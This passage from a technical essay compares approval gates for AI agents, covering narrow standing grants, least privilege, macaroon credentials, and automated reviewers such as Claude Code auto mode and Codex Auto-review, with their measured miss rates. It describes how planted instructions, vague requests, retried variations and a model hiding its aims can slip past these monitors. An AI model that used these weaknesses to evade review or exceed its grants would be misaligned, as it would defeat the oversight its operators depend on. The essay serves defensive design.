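If nobody is available, the time lost depends on the time limit. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that carried on after every expiry could spend 40 × 30 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, waiting and finish without making any of the 40 calls. An immediate refusal is better here. When a scheduled job on OpenClaw's main machine needs approval and no approval app is connected, the program denies the call at once and returns an error message with instructions for fixing the policy.

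Grouping the requests reduces the wait. Anthropic allows a developer to send several confirmations together. If the agent could prepare its calls in four groups of ten, the wait would be 4 × 6 = 24 minutes under the same assumptions. Grouping works only when the calls in a group don't depend on one another's results, which rules out much of what agents do.

A better reply to the four-hour wait is that most of those calls shouldn't have needed approval. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by their consequences and how easily they can be reversed. File reads run automatically, as do edits to a working copy if the program records the differences. A draft that colleagues can see requires a notification. Sending email, publishing grades and releasing software each need a person's approval of the exact action. Deleting data needs two people or the break-glass path. If only 2 of the 40 calls send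 something outside the team, the wait falls to 12 minutes. Ana's list of planned changes wouldn't wait at all, since anyone can delete it, so a program that refuses to write it delays her needlessly.

Sorting tools into these groups is harder than it sounds. A single tool can belong in several of them, as ZeroClaw's shell tool does. An edit may also be reversible only for a while. For example, a change to the build script is easy to undo until the pipeline runs the script, which may then publish something. This view is most convincing when the program can determine what a call will do, as with a tool that only sends email, and less convincing for a general-purpose shell.

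### When operators turn the gate off

Operators can also avoid the wait by turning off the approval gate, which removes its protection entirely. In OpenClaw, a single command applies the `yolo` preset, which permits every command, turns off ordinary prompts and sets the fallback to `full`. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking a person first as good for strict setups but "noisy for busy agents". It proposes having an automated reviewer handle the easier cases before a person sees them.

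This is good evidence that the developers, who know their users, consider the noise a problem. It doesn't establish how many operators have turned prompts off, or whether they did so because jobs stalled. OpenClaw's defaults make this harder to determine, because an operator who has never changed the settings is already running without ordinary prompts.

Even if the objection is right about behaviour, it is a reason to prompt less often, not to treat silence as approval. An operator who turns the gate off knows that it is off. With a permissive fallback, the setting still reads "ask", so the operator may keep relying on a check that doesn't happen at night.

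Work can also be easier to resume after a refusal than after a failed job. In the UT Austin design, a blocked action returns the reason, a snapshot of what the program found, and a proposed next action that the program has prepared but not carried out. In the morning, Ana would find a request that the maintainer can approve after a quick check, instead of an error message and a job to restart. For work that isn't urgent, this gives most of the benefit of waiting without leaving a session open all night.

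Requiring confirmation helps least with routine jobs. A job that emails the same report to the same client every night is outward-facing and irreversible, so on this view the maintainer would have to approve nearly the same request each time. OpenClaw keeps approval requests from scheduled jobs out of chat channels because each run would otherwise post a new card.

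## The case for a standing grant with narrow limits

The report that goes to the same client every night doesn't need a new approval every night. The maintainer could approve once that the agent may email that file to that client, once a night, until the contract ends in December. This standing grant would allow far less than ZeroClaw's grants, which store only a tool's name. On this view, broad grants are dangerous because the program discards most of what the approver agreed to, and the remedy is to store those terms and check each call against them.

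When no one is available to approve a tool call, the gate can only use a permission someone gave earlier or block the call. A list of permitted commands is one such permission, and an operator's instructions to an automated reviewer are another. Any unattended job that changes something therefore runs on some kind of advance approval, and the operator can only choose how closely that approval describes the job.

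Snowflake recommends leaving the normal prompts on for overnight jobs, because a stalled job is safer than a runaway one. To avoid the stall, the user starts a new job once by hand and approves the tools it needs, and later runs go ahead without prompting. The user approves the tools while watching a real run, which is much better than guessing in a settings page. But the approvals may apply too broadly. "Always allow" covers a tool on the whole machine, so a user who picks it for the nightly report also approves the tool for other jobs.

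A standing grant could also make better use of the maintainer's attention. Answering 40 separate prompts takes about 13 minutes, enough time to read a one-page description of the whole job with the repository open. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a single action.

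That gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure safety. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than unsafe, and they should approve most single commands because most are harmless. A list of file paths and dates might also get no more attention than a command does. Still, people evidently do push back on plans, and approval is of little use if the approver never objects.

### The fields of a grant

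A narrow grant is a record with ten fields:

- **Approver:** the person who gave the grant, under a verified identity.
- **Agent:** the agent that may use it.
- **Requester:** the person whose requests it covers.
- **Channel:** the chat, terminal or scheduled job that the request must come from.
- **Tool:** the tool that the agent may call.
- **Argument pattern:** the values that the call's arguments may take.
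- **Resource:** what the call may actually reach, such as one repository or one customer's account.
- **Expiry:** the time after which the grant no longer works.
- **Number of uses:** how many calls it covers.
- **Purpose:** the task it is for.

A call runs under a grant only if every field matches. If *G* is the set of grants in force and *c* is the call, the rule is:

```
allow(c)  =  there is a grant g in G such that
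             for every field f,  match(g.f, c.f) is true
```

A single grant has to match every part of the call. The gate mustn't take the tool from one grant and the requester from another. If Ana may write to a planning folder and Tom may read the source code, combining their grants this way would let Tom write to the planning folder, which nobody approved.

Several fields need more than a comparison of text. For the approver field, the gate has to check that this person was entitled to give the grant. For the number of uses, it has to reserve a use before the call starts, since otherwise two simultaneous calls could both take the last one. A missing field should match nothing, so that an approver who really means "any channel" has to write that down. (ZeroClaw's empty list of approvers worked the other way and admitted everyone.)

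An argument doesn't always lead to the resource its name suggests. A path inside the planning folder may be a link to a file elsewhere, so the program has to find the actual file before checking it against the grant. A relative path such as `docs/` also needs a fixed starting folder, or the grant will cover a different location whenever the agent changes folders.

Purpose is the hardest field to check, because comparing strings cannot establish whether a file write helps with a tidy-up. A program can at least tie the grant to a task identifier and end the grant when the task ends. *SkillScope* (2026) goes further for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It lets a skill reach a risky action only when the user's current task satisfies a condition attached to that action. Deciding what a task calls for takes some judgement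 about meaning, so *SkillScope* uses language models for part of the analysis and requires them to work from evidence about the skill. A gate that enforces purpose this way is no longer purely mechanical, and it can make the same mistakes as a language model.

### Two versions of the same approval

Suppose that at 14:00 on Tuesday the maintainer agrees that Ana's agent may write its list of planned changes. A program that stores the approval broadly keeps this:

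```
tool:      file_write
expiry:    end of session
```

A program that stores the full record keeps this:

```
approver:  maintainer (verified account)
agent:     tidy-bot
requester: Ana
channel:   team chat, thread "Tidy-up"
tool:      file_write
arguments: path = tidy/plan.md; content = text, up to 20,000 characters
resource:  the agent's working copy of the shared repository
expiry:    Tuesday, 18:00
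uses:      3
purpose:   list the changes planned for the tidy-up
```

The agent then requests three file writes. The bot keeps running overnight, and "session" here means the life of its process.

| Call | `file_write` for this session | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:05, for Ana, in her thread: write the list to `tidy/plan.md` | runs | runs |
| Tuesday 14:20, for Ana, in her thread: change `build.sh`, because of a sentence that an outsider planted in a file | runs | no match: wrong path |
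| Wednesday 09:30, for Tom, in another thread: replace `tidy/plan.md` with a list of his own | runs | no match: wrong requester, wrong channel, expired |

A call that doesn't match the record goes to the gate's usual prompt or fallback, so Tom can still get permission for his own list.

The record also has drawbacks. If the agent drafts its list, corrects it twice and then notices another mistake, the fourth write has no grant, although nobody would have objected to it. The record also does little to control what the agent writes in the file. A planted sentence could get the agent to add "delete the tests folder" to its list, and the write would match every field that a program can check. The grant doesn't cover deletion, so the tests would still be intact, but somebody would need to read the list before acting on it.

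### What current programs match on

No program in the comparison below keeps all ten fields, and they differ most in how they treat arguments.

Codex accepts `acceptForSession` as a session-wide answer to a command prompt, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. As noted earlier, OpenAI describes this as approving a type of action, but in practice the approval seems to be narrower. Mercer's *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?* relays an August 2026 bug report that the approval carries over only when the environment, command, working folder, terminal mode and permission profile all match. The same command in a different folder therefore prompts again. Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells agent tools, and the bug report was still open at the time, so this is promising evidence but not OpenAI's own specification. For file edits, Codex remembers the full path of each file.

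The other approach is to leave the arguments out of the stored approval. Lango stores only the session key and the tool's name. Mastra's *Tool approvals and permissions* documents a toolkit for building agents in which a developer can grant one tool for the session, but a user's standing answer to an approval prompt grants a whole category, such as "edit" or "execute". Mastra's sample code puts a tool in the "edit" category if its name contains "write" or "delete", so a user who gives the standing answer to a harmless write also approves every tool with "delete" in its name for the session. The sample puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the "read" category, which would include a tool called `send_email`.

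Zed, a code editor, lets users write patterns that match the text of a command, a file path or a web address. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the prompt can offer "always for" the tool or, when the editor can extract a safe pattern, "always for" that pattern. Zed saves either choice in its settings and has no option that lasts only for the session. For MCP tools, only the tool-wide choice is available, so Zed can't limit a tool that creates issues on a code-hosting service to one project.

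GitLab's assistant, Duo, started with a rule that treats safe and dangerous tools differently. Under the plan in *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a session approval covers any use of a safe tool, such as a text search, but covers a dangerous tool, such as a shell command, only when the arguments are exactly the same. The program stores a hash, a short value computed from the call, so even a small change to the call changes the hash and triggers another prompt.

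| Program | What a standing approval matches | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, commands | reportedly the command, folder, environment, terminal mode and permission profile | the same command after someone edits the script it runs |
| Codex, file edits | the full path of each file | any new content in those files |
| Lango | session key and tool name | any arguments |
| Mastra | tool, or category of tools | any arguments, and with a category any tool in it |
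| Snowflake, most tools | tool, within one chat | any arguments |
| Snowflake, database statements | the statement shown | the same statement after the data has changed |
| Zed | a pattern, or the whole tool | anything that fits the pattern, in later sessions too |
| GitLab Duo, dangerous tools | exact arguments at first, later also wildcards | with a wildcard, a whole group of commands |

These rules don't count uses, record a purpose, or have a separate field for the requester. In a shared chat, Ana and Tom therefore have separate grants only if the program gives them separate sessions. The lack of a requester field matters less in an editor with one user than in a chat bot.

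A program may already have the information for a narrower match. Lango, for example, compares arguments when it checks for a retry of an approved call, but not when it applies a session grant, which lasts longer and so has more room to go wrong. In Snowflake, a call to a stored procedure (a small program kept inside the database) may prompt again even after "always allow", and Snowflake suggests "allow for session" to users who want fewer prompts. For these calls, "allow for session" may therefore be more permissive than "always allow" while the session lasts.

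### Least privilege

The idea behind all ten fields is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or a mistake. It suits agents well because nobody has to predict how the agent will go wrong. A planted instruction or a misunderstanding can lead to the same bad write to the build script, and a grant that covers only `tidy/plan.md` doesn't allow that write in either case.

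Agents make least privilege harder to apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that people want agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The survey applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the tool may receive, how much data returns to the model, and how much authority a helper agent gets. The ten-field record has no field for returned data. If an agent looks up a customer's delivery address and the tool returns the whole account, the model receives payment details that it doesn't need and could leak. A fuller record would list which parts of a tool's response the program may pass to the model.

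A grant for one task also needs a fixed upper limit. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) combines tools chosen for each step with roles, fixed sets of permissions for jobs such as "research analyst" or "data engineer". The limits for each step change constantly, while the role excludes what the agent should never do in any task. If the tidy-up agent's role excludes publishing software, a hurried approver can't add that permission in the chat.

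### Passing part of a grant to a helper

Agents often hand part of a job to another agent. Suppose Ana's agent has permission to read and edit the documentation folder until 18:00 and starts a helper to look for broken links. The helper needs to read the folder but not edit it, so it should receive read-only access to that folder, for perhaps 20 minutes.

As a general rule, a helper's grant must be a subset of its parent's in every field, with no extra tools, wider paths or later expiry. Otherwise an agent could escape its own limits by starting a helper with more authority. The helper should usually get less authority than its parent, since it may read web pages or files that contain planted instructions. Each use by a helper must also count against the parent's remaining uses. If three helpers each received a separate copy of a grant with three uses left, they would have nine uses between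 them.

Snowflake avoids the problem by always prompting for subagents, its term for helpers, regardless of existing approvals. This is safe, but an overnight job can't start a helper unless someone is awake to answer.

The computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a more flexible answer, called capabilities, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). A capability identifies an object, such as a file, and the actions its holder may perform on it. A running program has a list of capabilities and can do nothing outside that list. When it starts a subordinate computation, it can pass on only capabilities it holds.

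*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example of what goes wrong without narrow limits. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. The user couldn't have written to that file directly, but the system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's. A chat agent with write access to the whole repository is in the same position when Tom asks it to "save this as `build.sh`". A requester field prevents this if the grant is for Ana alone. With capabilities, Tom's request would have to include his own permission to write to the file, which he doesn't have.

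Capabilities need protection against forgery once they leave the machine. Arnar Birgisson, Joe Gibbs Politz, Úlfar Erlingsson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a credential that its holder can restrict but not widen. It uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short signature. Nobody can produce the signature without the key or work back from the signature to the key. Each restriction uses the previous signature as its key:

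```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = docs")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 15:00")
```

Here the service that stores the files keeps the secret key *K*. It gives Ana's agent the first two lines of text and the signature *s1*, which together permit any action in the documentation folder. The agent adds the next two restrictions itself and passes all four lines to the helper with only the signature *s3*. When the helper makes a call, the service recomputes the whole chain from *K*, compares the result with *s3* and checks that each restriction holds. If the helper removes "action = read", the recomputed signature won't match *s3*. To produce one that matches, the helper would need *s1*, which it can't work out from *s3*.

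This suits unattended work because the agent can narrow a credential without contacting the maintainer or the service. A macaroon can also require another service to confirm, for example, that the maintainer's account is still active. But anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it within its restrictions, so the program should keep it out of the text that the model reads and writes. To limit the number of uses, the service has to keep a record, because copies of a macaroon are identical. If the parent and the helper run in the same program, the gate can compare their records without cryptography.

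### When a narrow-looking rule allows anything

The obvious objection is that argument patterns are hard to write well, especially for the shell. Interpreters such as Python and Node run whatever code they receive, so a rule that allows commands beginning with `python` also allows code that deletes files, sends messages or starts other programs. Anthropic treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

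Chained commands are also a risk, because a permitted command can share a line with a forbidden one. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a plain chain, checks each command separately and applies the strictest result. If the line contains more complicated features such as variables or redirected output, Codex treats the whole script as a single command. A rule for one part of the script won't match it, so Codex errs towards asking for approval.

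A rule that permits commands by how they begin can also let through harmful options. Some commands that normally only read can write a file with certain options, so OpenAI's Codex asks for approval of certain Git options in its stricter "untrusted" mode, even when the basic command is harmless. (Git is the program that tracks changes to code.) Rules can also be unsafe in combination. An agent that may both edit the file defining a project's scripts and run those scripts can run anything, so that file needs separate protection. Snowflake's default list of sensitive files includes `package.json`, where many projects keep their scripts.

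Exact matching avoids most of this. Salesforce calls it the safer option for its own coding agent, where approving `git status` doesn't approve `git status --short`. But exact matching also means more prompts. GitLab began with exact arguments for dangerous tools and later added wildcards, so that a user could approve all `npm` commands for a session. (npm installs packages and runs a project's scripts.) Codex users are prompted again when the agent changes folders. As a possible workaround for safe commands only, Mercer suggests a permanent rule that matches a command's opening words. That rule applies in every folder and outlasts the session, so a grant that is too narrow can lead people to use one that is much wider.

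### What people allow when they write the rules

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, but doesn't specify whether those are shares of all active users or only of the people who had made a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users have a very broad rule, which is about 97% of those who made one. In the second, about 24% of active users do, which is 48% of those who made one. Users with such a broad rule have more or less switched off the approval gate for the shell, and Anthropic reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

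Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. Anthropic published these figures when announcing its automated reviewer, and they support its case for replacing prompts. They also cover permanent rules on programmers' own machines, not approvals for a chat bot or a scheduled job.

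Even so, they weigh against any plan that depends on people writing careful patterns. Carelessness is probably only part of the reason. Coding agents write many short scripts and run each one once, so the commands all differ. They have only `python` in common, which leaves a user who wants the prompts to stop with no narrower pattern to choose.

The UT Austin course suggests that people who write their own rules add them one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and they can explain why skipping it is safe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, over a rule for all of `python`. This advice is sound, but judging by Anthropic's figures, advice alone is not enough.

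### Having the program draft the grant

A better reply is to have a language model write the limits for each task, so that people don't have to write patterns from scratch. Two papers take this approach. In *DRIFT* (2025), the model reads the user's instructions, divides the task into parts, lists the smallest set of functions that will complete it, and writes a checklist for each function's parameters, including how they depend on other functions. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a component of the AgentSandbox system produces a policy that lists allowed and restricted tools, limits on their parameters, and the user data that the task needs. Ana's request could go through a similar step, and the maintainer would see a completed record instead of ten empty fields.

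The model can still draft a record that is too wide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives limits from parts of a plain-language request. It warns that dividing up the task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can lead to a wider permission than the user meant. "Tidy the repository" might mean renaming a few folders or deleting half of them. Drafting the grant before the agent opens any file helps, because text planted in a file then can't influence it. In a group chat, the program also has to separate Ana's request from everything else people have posted.

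The maintainer needs a way to judge the draft without being an expert in patterns. In Codex's rule files, the writer can list commands that each rule should match and commands that it shouldn't, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. A grant could come with the same kind of list. For the tidy-up, the maintainer would see that `tidy/plan.md` matches and that `build.sh` and `tidy/old/plan.md` don't, which is much easier to check than the pattern itself.

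It isn't yet clear how well generated limits work in daily use. *Authorization Architectures* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them, and argues that tests should measure wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. It reports that AgenTRIM, which narrows an agent's tools at each step, was tested on AgentDojo, a set of adversarial tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) also tests task-based permissions, using requests that a language model generated and labels that independent experts checked. Such requests are probably tidier than what Ana and Tom type into a group chat.

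### Replacing the shell with smaller tools

An argument schema avoids patterns for shell commands altogether. It is a formal description of the arguments that a tool accepts, and a program can check a call against it before running anything. JSON Schema is a common format for this. For Ana's list, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": { "const": "tidy/plan.md" },
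    "content": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 20000 }
  },
  "required": ["path", "content"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The path can have only one value, the content must be text of limited length, and the call can't include anything else. A developer could go further and build a tool called `save_tidy_plan` with no path argument, so the agent couldn't choose the wrong path. Likewise, a tool that runs one of four named test suites is much easier to approve in advance than a shell used to run tests.

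Somebody has to build these tools, though, and the effort is more worthwhile for recurring jobs, such as a nightly report or weekly clean-up, than for work nobody has done before. A schema also checks the form of an argument, not whether it makes sense. It can require the client's exact email address, but it can't detect that the attached report contains last month's figures.

### Setting broad rules aside

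A program can also ignore a grant that is too broad. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges tool calls, but the user's permission rules still apply first. Auto mode therefore suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for all `python` commands, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The settings file does not change, and the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode.

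Some programs do this for particular tools. Codex always prompts for approval before calling a connected app's tool that is labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This rule depends on the tool's maker labeling it honestly and carefully, because a destructive tool without the label doesn't trigger the prompt.

A developer could apply the same idea to session grants. The gate would accept a grant for `tidy/plan.md`, but refuse to store one for `python` and offer a narrower record instead. This protects people from their own broad rules, but no narrow pattern will cover a scheduled job that needs to run a new Python script every night. Without the broad rule, the program has to refuse the script, wait for the maintainer, or hand it to an automated reviewer.

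## The case for an automated reviewer or a sandbox instead of a prompt

Some developers think a program can run a new Python script every night and report the results without the maintainer's approval. They have two reasons.

The argument for an automated reviewer is that a model can read the particular script and compare it with what the user asked for. The argument for a sandbox is that what a script can access matters more than whether anyone approved it. A script that can only read one folder of data and write one report, with no network access, can't do much harm.

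A reviewer can also apply conditions that rules can't express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that projects write for Claude Code with the program's built-in controls. One of its examples, "never commit secrets", depends on what a commit contains. No permission pattern inspects that, but a model that reads the call can at least try to.

### How auto mode decides on a call

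Claude Code's auto mode, which came up earlier because it suspends broad allow rules, is the best-documented reviewer of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains the design. Anthropic began making it the default for interactive sessions in August. A tool call goes through the following steps, and the first one that settles the matter applies:

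1. The program checks the user's deny, ask and allow rules, apart from the broad allow rules it has suspended.
2. Actions that only read, and file edits inside the working folder, go ahead. Writes to a list of protected paths are an exception.
3. A classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of any helper agent.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

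A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons through it and may clear the call. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This means the agent can't argue the classifier into an approval, and text planted in a file can't reach the classifier directly. But it also means the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent names one, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a listing or made it up.

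The classifier often has to determine how far a request extends. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete the team's copies on the server. According to Anthropic's current documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block on a force push, which overwrites history on the server. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that push, so it resembles per-action confirmation more than a session grant.

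In Ana's case, auto mode would let the agent write its list without a prompt because the file is in the working folder. It would also let the agent edit `build.sh` without a prompt, unless the script were on a protected path. Anthropic allows such edits because people can review them later through version control. The maintainer might not hear about the publishing step either. By default, the classifier allows pushes to the repository where the agent is working, although it still checks them for things like secrets. If only the maintainer may allow a push, the team has to add a rule or a restriction on the server.

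### Repeated blocks with nobody attached

In an interactive session, manual approval returns after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

A job started with `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code without an interactive screen, may have nobody to approve its actions. In March, Anthropic's solution was to end the process. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A developer can also attach a tool that answers permission prompts.

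Continuing suits a job with ten separate parts, since one blocked upload doesn't cost the other nine. But Anthropic had presented the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, and an unattended run now lacks it. The agent can go on trying variations, and each one gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, which is the miss rate Anthropic measured on one set of real cases, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

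```
1 - 0.83^n      n = 3:  43%      n = 20:  98%
```

These figures overstate the danger, because a classifier that blocks a command once will probably block a close copy of it. Still, Anthropic removed the limit on attempts when nobody is watching, which is when a limit seems most useful.

Other defaults are more cautious. A `claude -p` run with no mode set starts in manual mode, so calls that need approval fail unless the operator has set up a way to approve them. In auto mode, Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

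### Reviewers in Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI describes Auto-review in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The working agent stays in the same sandbox, under the same approval policy, with the same limits on files and network. When it asks to go beyond those limits, a second agent answers in place of the user. If the operator has set the policy to "never", the agent can't ask, so an unattended job that relies on Auto-review needs a policy that permits requests for approval.

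*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, so three interruptions are a large improvement during the day. However, an overnight job that stops to ask still sits idle until morning.

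A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again.

OpenClaw's reviewer has less authority. If a command matches neither the operator's list nor a built-in rule for safe commands, the reviewer may allow one low-risk run, but it can't create a standing grant. The request goes to a person if the command is doubtful, risky or impossible to parse, if it contains text that tries to instruct the reviewer, or if the reviewer times out.

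| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenClaw auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | most calls that no rule settles, except reads and edits in the working folder | requests that need approval, mainly to go beyond the sandbox | commands that match no rule |
| What the reviewer sees | user messages, tool calls and project instructions | the conversation, including tool output, and the exact request | the command, its folder, its host, the names of environment variables and an automatic analysis |
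| After repeated refusals | manual approval, or continued work if nobody is attached | the turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | not applicable, since a person receives each doubtful command |

The inputs OpenClaw lists for its reviewer don't include the user's request, so the reviewer can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether Ana asked for it. That is a reasonable basis for approving a single harmless command, and it helps explain why the reviewer can't approve anything broader.

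If OpenClaw's reviewer refers a command to a human and nobody can answer, OpenClaw uses the machine's fallback setting. If that setting is `full`, the command may run even though the reviewer declined to allow it. An operator who adds the reviewer but keeps a permissive fallback is therefore protected only in the easy cases.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Most of the available error rates come from the companies that make the reviewers. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. OpenAI used real requests for its usability figure and artificial cases for its safety figures. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic published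 the results.

| Reviewer and test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, employees' calls | harmless calls blocked | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 overreaching actions | dangerous actions missed | 17% |
| Auto mode, artificial data theft | dangerous actions missed | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks | attacks missed, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto-review, employees' requests | requests approved | 99.1% |
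| Auto-review, artificial overreach | dangerous actions missed | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, artificial prompt injection | attacks missed | 0.7% |

The false-positive rate is low enough for unattended work. In the earlier example of a 40-call job, a 0.4% rate means about a 15% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Waiting for a person would have added four hours.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

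More than half of those misses come from the second stage. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, which would make long jobs tiresome. The second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% and also let through about ten percentage points more of the overreaching actions. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something in the conversation as consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change and doesn't mention overwriting the branch's history.

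Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the unseen attacks, so it slightly overstates the improvement. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one still cut that to nearly 8%.

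Trębacz and colleagues got OpenAI's 99.1% by comparing the reviewer's decisions with users' earlier approvals, so it measures agreement with those users rather than correctness. Their figure for prompt injection covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Across all attack categories, including deletion and tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although they consider most of the extra misses too minor to matter.

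They also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request sound innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

### Tests with planted instructions

In August, Anthropic announced the results of a prompt-injection test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each on several models. The attacks were designed to cause irreversible harm, such as theft of private data or financial fraud, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test and about a week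 before Anthropic published, so the comparison may already be out of date.

The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because even with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI figures show a larger drop, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. But Auto-review also keeps the sandbox, which full access removes, so the drop can't all be attributed to the reviewer.

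The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. If all 720 were independent, a result of zero would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%.

Simon Willison, a developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love this result to prove him wrong. But he wanted more independent confirmation first, and gave the example of harmful instructions that arrive with a third-party software package.

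### Tests by outside researchers

The independent results are much less favourable, partly because the researchers chose harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release, using requests that left the target or extent of the task unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testing found a false-negative rate as high as 81%, and that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review.

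This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic says the classifier goes wrong on unclear requests, and edits that never reach the classifier count as misses here. The 81% is still a useful warning for unattended jobs, since people often give vague instructions and an agent running at night can't ask what they meant.

*Ajar* (2026) found that verdicts depend heavily on where an instruction appears. The researchers got the agent to propose test calls by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is defensible if the user wrote the message, but less so if a bot is relaying everyone's messages from a group chat. Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside,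 even on request, so the finding may not extend to every kind of call.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes instead of verdicts. They ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks, each with some harm that a careless agent could cause. Harm occurred on 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On a second set of 102 tasks, in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step.

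The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and the classifier was an OpenAI model, so these aren't error rates for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The researchers ran each task only once and were also promoting their own rival system. But the hidden-code tasks expose a weakness that a better model wouldn't fully remove. In one, the user asks for a database migration and the agent runs `make migrate`. That command is what the user wanted, but the file that defines it also deletes three tables, which the classifier can't learn from the command. Even if the agent reads the file first, auto mode hides the contents from the classifier to protect it from planted instructions.

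### Running the command before approving it

The rival system, Caper, combines a reviewer with a sandbox. It handles a shell command as follows:
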